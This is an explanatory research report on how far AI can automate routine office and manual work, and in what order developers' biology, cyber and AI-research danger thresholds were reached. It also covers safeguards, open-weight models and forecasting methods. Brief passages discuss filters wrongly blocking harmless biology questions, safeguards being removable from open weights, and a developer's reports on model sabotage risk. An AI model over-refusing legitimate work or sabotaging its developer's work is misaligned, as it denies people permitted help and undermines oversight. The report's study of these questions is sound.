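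OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for its competitor Claude Opus 4.7. Both scores are well above parity, which is somewhat above 50% because ties count in the model's favor. If two people were equally good and graders called a tenth of their comparisons ties, each would "win or tie" 55% of the time.

The 84.9% score comes from comparisons with human work, so it doesn't measure how much of the work a firm could use unchecked. Work that loses a comparison may still be usable, and work that wins may contain an error that the human's version also has. The tasks were also easier than a real job in that each request included all the context, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less. The test leaves out work that requires conversations with other people, a firm's own software or a lot of tacit knowledge.

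GDPval also favors less routine work. Its designers compared their measure of computer work with an established classification of jobs and found that more digital jobs tended to be less routine. The test does include some clerks, and the news site Gizmodo reported that models did particularly well on the tasks of rental clerks and of shipping and inventory clerks. They also did well on software developers' tasks, so their success wasn't limited to routine work.

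Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has run newer models on a different version of the test, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. It uses OpenAI's tasks but ranks models only against each other, so it can't show how they compare with people. Claude Opus 5.5 led in November 2026, with models from Meta and Kimi so close behind that the order could be due to chance.

New models don't always do better at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, did slightly worse than its predecessor on an earlier version of the same test, while taking about half as many steps per task.

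### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid projects from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that professionals had done through Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The median project took 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

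When the index launched in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%. Graders had assessed only 218 projects by then, because the US government had restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. Scale's leaderboard has no model newer than Fable 5, so the index can't yet show how much better the autumn 2026 models are.

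GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on GDPval but in only 6% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work probably explains more of this gap than the length of the projects. Many GDPval tasks involve producing documents or spreadsheets, while the index includes animation, architecture and three-dimensional design. Projects in the index are also longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that models didn't fail more often on projects that took people longer.

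One project was to create a new version of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another was to produce a dimensioned floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of the bathroom with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Among the earlier systems' failed projects, the most common problem was poor quality (45.6%), followed by incomplete work (35.7%).

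Few of these projects are routine. The index also excludes physical work and any work that requires dealing directly with a client, such as customer service. Its 16% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a routine job like bookkeeping AI can do. The index probably understates how much routine office work AI can automate, but it can't show by how much.

The index also gives some evidence about whether AI can check AI's work. Its designers built an automated judge and adjusted it until it gave earlier models about the same pass rate as human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. Judging a floor plan is much harder than matching an invoice to a purchase order, so AI may not fail this way when checking accounts. But where no simple rule can confirm the answer, a firm that replaces both the worker and the checker with AI may not notice how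 much of the work is bad.

### Tests closer to routine office work

A few tests come closer to everyday office work. In AutomationBench-AA, a model carries out business workflows in simulated office software. In OSWorld-Verified, it operates a desktop computer from screenshots, as a clerk might when copying figures between programs that don't connect. GDP.pdf tests how well it answers questions about long professional documents.

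In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. In an earlier attempt, a colleague had found that AI failed every task he took from his own job.

| Test | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Average share of each task's objectives met without breaking a rule | 69% (GPT-6 Astra) |
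| OSWorld-Verified | Tasks completed | 78.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| GDP.pdf | Attempts that meet every criterion | 31% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Epoch's own work | Average share of the marking criteria met | 65% (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1) |

The scores measure different things, which matters for automation. A model that averages 69% of objectives could finish 69% of workflows and make no progress on the rest, or it could do about two-thirds of every workflow and finish none. A firm could automate a lot of work in the first case and hardly any in the second. GDP.pdf uses a stricter scoring rule and its best score is much lower, but it also tests harder work than most clerks do.

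These tests suggest that models can do a large part of ordinary computer work but still make too many mistakes to do most of it unsupervised. A direct test would allow a stronger conclusion. A good one would give a model several thousand real invoices or claims from an ordinary firm, let it finish them alone, and compare its error rate with the clerks'.

Customer service has the same gap. Support centers are an obvious place to expect automation because they handle similar problems repeatedly, but the large study of support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured how much AI helped people who were still answering the customers. Artificial Analysis runs a simulated test, τ³-Banking, in which a model searches a bank's documents and takes several steps to resolve a problem. A result on that test would be better evidence about automation, though a simulation can't show how often real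 customers give up and ask for a person.

### Why half the time isn't enough

METR measures time horizons by giving models tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people from seconds to many hours. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

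A 50% horizon is useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether to leave one unsupervised. No firm wants a payroll system that works every other month. The relation between the two horizons is easy to calculate if a model has the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

P(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of failure. P falls to 50% when t is 0.693/λ, and to 80% when t is 0.223/λ. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, whatever the value of λ.

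The measured 80% horizons are much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

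| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failure risk were constant | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1 h 35 min | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1 h 54 min | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3 h 52 min | 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

So the risk of failure isn't spread evenly over the length of a task. Some short tasks probably contain a step that the model can't do at all. If so, making a model better at long tasks won't necessarily make it reliable at short ones. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4, but the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4. But the estimates are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so the contrast between the two models could be partly due to chance.

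Routine work often requires a success rate well above 80%. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the 99% horizon would be about 1.4% of the 50% horizon, or ten minutes for Opus 4.6. If success instead follows the kind of S-shaped curve that METR fits, extending that curve to 99% gives about 20 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and METR's tasks can't precisely measure success rates that close to 100%. But they show that a twelve-hour horizon at 50% is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right 99 times in 100.

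Task length is rarely what makes routine work hard to automate. A clerk may need only three minutes to process an invoice, which was within the time horizon of even 2025's models. A firm needs to know how often a model gets such a task wrong and whether anyone will notice, and METR's software tasks are a poor guide to that. In the Remote Labor Index, task length made no clear difference to success, which is another reason not to apply METR's time horizons to work in general.

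### How many firms use it

In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and in *AI and Employment* by the economist Alex Tabarrok (both August 2026). That is fast growth from a fairly low level, but the share overstates automation because it includes firms that only draft a few emails with a chatbot as well as those that have automated their accounts.

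Large firms have gone further. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents are systems that carry out several steps by themselves. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The flat figure could mean that agents don't save much. It could also mean that the savings haven't arrived yet, that firms are spending them on software and new staff, or that competition is forcing firms to pass them on to customers as lower prices. A yes-or-no question about profit also misses further gains at firms that had already said yes. The survey is therefore decent evidence that large firms are trying to automate more work, but weak evidence of how much they have automated.

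Freelance markets may react to AI faster than firms, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, collects figures from Upwork and the data company Vollna. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was clearly hurting contracts of $500 or less. Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million projects posted in 2025 and found that postings had fallen in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation.

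Postings for entry-level projects fell a further 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while all postings fell 19.1%. The overall fall therefore matches about two-thirds of the decline in simple work. AI may have caused some of that overall fall too, but so may weak demand or clients moving to other websites, and a count of postings can't separate these causes.

Huxiu's explanation is that clients now use a chatbot to translate a document or write a product description themselves. This is assistance rather than full automation, because the client still does part of the job, but the freelancer loses the work either way. People can therefore lose routine work to AI before AI can do that work alone, and automation rates like those of the Remote Labor Index don't measure this effect.

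Some of the demand has moved to other work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, written with Upwork and published in November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Huxiu reports that income per contract for generative AI and creative production fell 13% in a year while the number of contracts rose 90%. These findings are compatible, because AI projects could pay more than other projects but less than they did a year earlier. OpenAI and Upwork both have an interest in a hopeful account, so the falls that Upwork admitted to are probably the more trustworthy evidence.

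### Young workers

The most discussed evidence on employment is about people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It didn't find a similar loss across the whole workforce.

AI could cause this pattern if firms give a chatbot the simple work they used to give trainees. They can do this without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners each year, so the effect would appear first among young workers. The number of entry-level freelance projects fell similarly.

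There are other explanations, though. Many of the exposed jobs are in software and other technology, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Beginners usually suffer most when firms stop hiring, whatever the reason. Some managers may also be hiring fewer people because they expect AI to do the work soon. In that case AI would be affecting jobs, but this wouldn't show that it can already do them.

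A relative gap can also overstate job losses. Suppose employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 95 while employment in other jobs rose from 100 to 117. Employment in exposed jobs would then be 19% lower than in other jobs, even though it had fallen only 5%. AI might also give firms a reason to hire more beginners, since it helped beginners far more than experts in Brynjolfsson's earlier study of support agents.

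Comparing young people in exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm would rule out some of these explanations, such as interest costs, which affect all of a firm's departments. It wouldn't rule out overhiring, because a firm can overhire programmers without overhiring receptionists. The evidence is worth taking seriously as an early sign of automation, but it doesn't show how much of the 19% is due to AI.

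### Why firms take so long

Patwardhan and colleagues note that technologies such as electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. This is partly why they developed GDPval, which lets researchers measure what AI can do before firms adopt it.

The cost of checking is a large part of the delay. Suppose a person asks a model to do a job, checks the result and redoes it herself if it is bad. If the job takes w by hand, checking takes c, and the model succeeds with probability p, the average time is

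c + (1 − p) × w

A report that takes seven hours to write may take one hour to check. With a model that succeeds 85% of the time, the average time per report falls to about two hours, a saving of 71%. An invoice that takes three minutes to process may take two minutes to check. The same model saves only 18% of the time spent on invoices, and if somebody checks every invoice, even a perfect model can save no more than a third.

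This helps explain why AI can save a consultant hours before it can replace a clerk. A consultant gains a lot from a model that is often wrong, but a firm processing invoices saves a lot only when it stops checking most of them. To do that safely, the firm needs a model with a very low error rate or a cheap way to find the doubtful invoices.

OpenAI estimated that models could do GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. But as Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* points out, that estimate counts only the model's running time and fees, not the human attention that a real workplace needs. The Remote Labor Index gives a less favorable comparison. Its designers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 that clients paid a freelancer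 on average. Many attempts probably cost less, but someone would still have to check which ones were acceptable.

Firms also have to give a model the knowledge that their staff haven't written down, connect it to old software and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Axios that he expected AI to create economic value as "a complement to workers". OpenAI benefits if people find its products unthreatening, but the surveys so far fit his view better than they fit rapid replacement of workers.

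Adoption is slow partly because of AI's limited abilities. A model that could learn a firm's habits by itself, operate its old software and recognise its own mistakes would be much easier to adopt. Some of managers' apparent caution may therefore be a reasonable response to what AI still can't do.

### Robots and manual work

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews how well robots do when they have to perceive their surroundings and decide what to do. It covers demonstrations and commercial use up to February 2026, and leaves out robots that repeat a fixed movement, as on a car assembly line.

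| Task | Stage reached | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory | About 95% accurate, a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Folding ordinary laundry | Works in the laboratory | 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, 75% with harder items such as jeans |
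| Cleaning a kitchen after a meal | Serious limits even in the laboratory | No robot has done the whole job |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Separate skills only, such as grilling meat |

These results fit Frey and Osborne's point that engineers automate manual work by changing the workplace. A company can keep people out of a picking robot's way, but the dishes, dirt and furniture in a kitchen keep changing, even if cleaning it every evening is repetitive for a person.

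The same contrast appears within laundry. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them met the company's quality standard. Towels are flat and nearly identical. No robot yet folds the full range of ordinary clothes commercially, although one has folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never been in.

Rivière and Denain consider this ability to cope with new objects and places, which they call transfer, the main obstacle. They think speed matters less, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This argument holds for the faster robots. In 20 hours, a robot that works at a third of a person's speed does nearly seven hours' worth of human work, close to a normal shift. A robot that works at a tenth of the speed does two hours' worth and would have to be very cheap to be worth buying.

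Most of the laboratory figures come from the companies that make the robots, often from edited videos. Independent tests are starting to appear, but they have problems too. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboArena, a public ranking that relies on volunteers to compare pairs of robot programs. Some teams didn't complete all the comparisons they had agreed to make, and the site now marks programs with too few trials. PhAIL, another ranking, tests robots by having them move items between bins, because its makers thought household tests didn't measure the steady output that warehouses need.

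Language models may help with the thinking in manual work sooner than with the movement. In Project Fetch, Anthropic had teams of employees program a robot dog with or without Claude's help, and later tested newer models working alone. Anthropic describes a progression in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work alone. The newer models still struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely.

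## In what order have developers' own danger thresholds been reached?

By developers' own ratings, AI reached the threshold for helping novices with known kinds of biological weapons first, in mid-2025, and the threshold for dangerous cyber attack ability in 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic still judged that none of its models could replace top specialists in creating new weapons or double the pace of AI progress. These dates don't establish whether AI could help novices with dangerous biology before it could automate routine work, because no developer has a danger threshold for routine work. Developers gave several of the ratings as precautions because they couldn't rule out a danger.

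### What counts as dangerous

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy with capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes its thresholds as if-then commitments to protect a model more strictly against misuse and theft if it reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that a model reaches the critical threshold for biology when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need.

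The three companies describe those attackers differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "novice" actors as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which may include a poorly funded group with a trained biologist.

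The English and film graduates in Zhang's study would probably not count as novices by Anthropic's or OpenAI's definition. The undergraduates in the Active Site trial come closer to fitting those definitions. A model could therefore reach the two companies' thresholds while giving complete beginners little useful help.

The main thresholds, in simplified form, are:

| Developer and level | Biology | Cyber attack | AI research |
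|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon; at a higher level, replace a world-leading specialist in creating new ones | No threshold | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, High | Help novices create known threats | Remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
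| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without a person | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Fully automate AI research, or make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Substantially speed up AI progress; at a higher level, automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |

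The lower biology thresholds concern assistance, because a person still makes the weapon, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly concern automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that AI might make human hackers much more capable before it automates their work. If OpenAI had modelled its cyber threshold on its biology threshold, its models might therefore have reached it earlier.

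Under these policies, developers also compare models with a world that has little or no modern AI. OpenAI's baseline for novices in biology is the tools of 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. Suppose novices succeed at a task 5% of the time with 2021 tools, 15% with last year's model and 17% with a new one. The new model adds 12 percentage points by OpenAI's measure but only two over last year's model. With a fixed baseline, a danger still counts after everyone has access to it. But most later models of similar ability will also reach the same threshold, so only the first rating is much help in working out the order.

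### The dated record

The main dates come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025), *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (February 2026) and *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026).

| Date | Ability | Model | The developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Helping people with basic training make known weapons | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic couldn't rule it out |
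| July 2025 | High in biology | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as reached, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | High in cyber attack | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as reached, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | Critical in cyber attack | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI named it the first model at this level |
| September 2026 | Replacing top specialists in creating new weapons | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic judged it not reached |
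| September 2026 | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic found no sustained doubling |

Anthropic introduced a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) with Claude Opus 4. It explained in the model's *System card* that it couldn't rule out that the model could give the level of help that required them, although the result of its planning trial was below its own fivefold mark. OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its High rating. It later gave ChatGPT agent that rating in July, though it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

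In its earlier system card for o1-preview, a model from September 2024, OpenAI judged that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It didn't think the model could enable non-experts to make one, because they would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI rated this risk Medium, a level it dropped from its framework the following year. This order fits the expert-first argument only weakly, because helping an expert plan is an easier test than enabling a novice to make the threat.

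Anthropic's position on known weapons became firmer in 2026. It treated Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September as able to help people develop such weapons when they otherwise couldn't. Smaller models don't automatically get the same rating. Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 5 gave these people limited help, though it was uncertain about this.

### A threshold that changed

The finding on new weapons depends partly on a change of definition. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold, which it calls CB-2, on 26 May and called the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the older version as focusing on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. A model meets the new version only if it can replace scarce, world-leading expertise across the whole project.

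Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such a model might have reached the older threshold, but it is harder to say that it reached the newer one, because a team can get significant help and still need a leading specialist. The record therefore supports the claim that novices got help with known weapons before AI could replace specialists in creating new ones, but not the claim that novices gained before experts did.

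The tests behind this judgement also have weaknesses. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from 28 May 2026, three months before that model's release. Anthropic relied heavily on its small studies with people instead.

### Cyber attack and AI research

OpenAI went from being uncertain about Astra's cyber ability to rating it Critical in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it said that it couldn't rule out Critical ability, based on recent tests and expert assessments. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. It gave Astra the rating on 1 September.

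Google DeepMind uses *alert thresholds* to flag when a model may soon reach a critical level. According to ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attack but not the critical level. An alert is a lower standard than either of OpenAI's ratings, so the date Gemini reached it doesn't belong in the same sequence.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is unusually high. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year, at double the pace it would become 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output might not double the pace, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

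In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In July, it judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. No developer appears to have announced that a model has reached any of the research thresholds in the table.

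### How much a precaution proves

A precautionary rating is evidence that a developer takes a danger seriously, but not that the ability exists. How early a developer acts depends on how likely the ability must be before it adds safeguards. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the chance that the model has a dangerous ability is 10% for the first release, then 30%, 60% and 90%. The company will add safeguards at the first release if it acts at 10%, but not until the third, a year later, if it waits until the ability is more likely than not.

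Anthropic seems to have used different standards of proof for different dangers. It applied the safeguards for help with known weapons because it couldn't rule out that ability. When it struggled to rule out that a model had reached the research threshold, it still judged that the model hadn't, but responded to the doubt by committing to publish reports on the risk that its newest models might sabotage its work. Under these standards, biology would have appeared first in the record even if the two abilities had advanced at the same speed.

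gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* raises the opposite worry, arguing that weak measurement biases developers towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. This could happen if a company demands clear proof of danger and good tests don't exist. The criticism is fair for the CB-2 judgement, but in the early biology ratings, weak evidence led to more protection. Anthropic also added protections to Mythos 5 against help with new weapons after deciding that the model had not reached CB-2.

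The Active Site trial used models from the same period as the 2025 ratings and didn't confirm those ratings. That doesn't make the ratings mistaken, because the trial couldn't rule out a substantial gain and its results came later. But the ratings aren't independent confirmation that novices had become able to do the work.

All three companies rely on judgement as well as test scores. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Judgement is hard to avoid while the tests are imperfect, but it means two companies could give similar models different ratings.

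### Thresholds of different heights

OpenAI rated a model High in biology seven months before it rated one High in cyber attack. The order was reversed at the higher level, Critical, which OpenAI announced for cyber attack in September 2026 and has not announced for biology. The same level is not necessarily as hard to reach in one field as in the other.

Developers' danger thresholds don't cover routine work, so the order in which they were reached can't show whether AI automated that work before or after it helped novices with dangerous biology. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the four areas in which Google tests for dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cybersecurity; AI research; and harmful manipulation.

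OpenAI's criteria help explain the omission. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company defines "severe" harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Automation might cost workers that much in wages, but the losses would probably build up over years, giving governments time to retrain people or support their incomes. OpenAI could therefore build a model that automates most office work without reaching any of its biology or cyber thresholds.

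The thresholds for AI research are a poor measure of when AI can automate routine work. A model could settle expense claims long before it could replace a top research team, which is a far harder task.

If a developer wrote the missing threshold for routine work, that work could come before or after biology in the record, depending on which existing threshold the developer copied. Under OpenAI's biology wording, the test for customer support would be whether AI could meaningfully help a novice support agent. Brynjolfsson's study of support agents found in 2023 that it could, about two years before the rating of Claude Opus 4. Under Anthropic's research wording, the test for invoice clerks would be whether AI could replace all of them at a competitive cost. The evidence on office work doesn't show that this has happened yet.

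### What a model can do and what a novice can get

Developers usually rate a model's ability without its safeguards. OpenAI, for example, tests a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way to get the same help. A novice using the ordinary product gets a more limited version.

Anthropic sells the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their *System Card* (2026) says Fable is available for general use, with added safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Two people using the same underlying model can therefore get very different help.

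A company's safeguards can include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, running separate software that checks questions and answers, looking for suspicious patterns of use, and giving fuller access only to people it has vetted. Suppose novices succeed at a task 5% of the time without a model and 20% of the time with full access to one. If safeguards stop nine in ten novices from getting the extra help, the average success rate is 6.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%). The average gain falls from 15 percentage points to 1.5, though the model's ability hasn't changed. The average could understate the remaining risk if the people who get through are also the most skilled.

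Strict safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. Suppose 100 of every million biology questions are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless questions, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked questions would be dangerous. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5's filters blocked many ordinary biology questions until an update in August 2026 cut the false blocks by about 85%. The same cut in this example would leave about 1,500 harmless questions blocked. Such a change wouldn't give novices more access to dangerous help if the filter had become better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones, but it might if the filter had simply become more permissive.

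In September, Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists wider access. This helps trained people benefit before novices do, regardless of what the model could do for either group. The order in which people benefit therefore depends partly on company policy, which companies can change.

### Open-weight models

These safeguards depend on the developer controlling the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that other people can run it on their own computers. Google DeepMind (2025) warned that access to the weights allows people to remove most safeguards. The developer also can't monitor how people use their own copies, or stop them by closing their accounts.

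*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) estimates that open models trail the best closed models by about four months. If that lag applied to biology and cyber, open models would have matched Claude Opus 4's biology ability by about September 2025 and would match Astra's cyber ability by about January 2027. A developer's safeguards would then delay general access to an ability by only months.

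The lag in biology could be longer or shorter than this. A developer could leave dangerous biology out of an open model's training data, which might weaken the model in that field without making it much worse at office work. A model could also do well on general tests but poorly at diagnosing failed experiments. The largest open models need expensive hardware, though a user can rent it. A novice might find such a model harder to set up than a chatbot is to use, unless someone else offers it as a finished product.

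Open models can also affect the safeguards on closed ones. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind also considers whether comparable models are already available. This is reasonable for one company, since blocking help that people can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm, but if every company does this, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

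Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what competitors do. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its stronger protections can delay a novice's access to Claude but can't prevent access to a comparable open model.

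## How well can the order be forecast?

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI's abilities in biology. Most expected models to match a top team of virologists on a written test only after 2030, but a model did so in April 2025. They also greatly overestimated how many beginners mid-2025 models would help to finish laboratory work. Errors in opposite directions can reverse the expected order of two abilities even if each forecast date is off by only a few years.

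### Four ways to forecast

The simplest method, trend extrapolation, assumes that past progress will continue at the same pace. *AI and biological risk*, a forecast posted on the Effective Altruism Forum after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, used this method. It started from GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and assumed that the horizon would double every four months. Two doublings take it past eight hours, so the predicted date for an eight-hour horizon was about April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February 2026, so the extrapolation was only slightly too slow.

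Extrapolation works best when the same thing has been measured many times. It isn't possible for novices in the laboratory, because a single large trial gives only one data point. The forum author used the software trend to help forecast a biological ability, reasoning that AI could help experts develop new threats once it could complete eight-hour tasks fairly reliably. The author admitted that software tasks are at best a very weak proxy for that ability.

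A smooth trend can also hide sudden changes in particular skills. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models adding large numbers, which they did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. Extrapolating the earlier scores would not have predicted that improvement. Researchers disagree about how often such jumps happen and whether better methods could predict them.

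Expert surveys can cover abilities that have no measured trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists experts' direct knowledge of the field as a strength of surveys, but warns that answers depend heavily on the wording of the questions and that respondents may be unusually optimistic about their own field.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a doctor might put a patient's risk of a heart attack at 2% if he quits smoking and 6% if he doesn't. Conditional forecasts help with planning because a government can decide in advance what to do if a test result crosses a threshold, but they don't give the date when it will cross.

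The fourth method is a risk chain, which breaks a disaster into steps, estimates each one and multiplies the estimates. Righetti used one for his six-factor estimate of epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimate was that the AI help he imagined would raise the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6%, while he had estimated a rise from 0.15% to about 1%. This gives his figures some support, but the reviewers worked from his report, so their numbers may have stayed close to his.

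*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to connect such chains to test results. Experts estimate how much each step would change for models at several levels of ability, so a developer can look up the estimated risk when a new model reaches a given level. The method includes a Delphi study, in which people give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. This can correct misunderstandings, but it can also lead the group to agree on the wrong number.

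Researchers have hardly any real attacks to check their estimates against. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls checking estimates against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge. It adds that groups of experts disagree, so even the human estimates that researchers might use to judge an automated forecaster are uncertain.

### Turning two dates into an order

As a made-up example, suppose a forecaster expects ability A in 2028 and ability B in 2030. Her standard deviation for each date is three years, which means she thinks each ability has about a two-in-three chance of arriving within three years of its expected date. How sure should she be that A will come first?

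If her uncertainty about each date follows a bell curve, the answer is

P(A before B) = Φ( d / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) )

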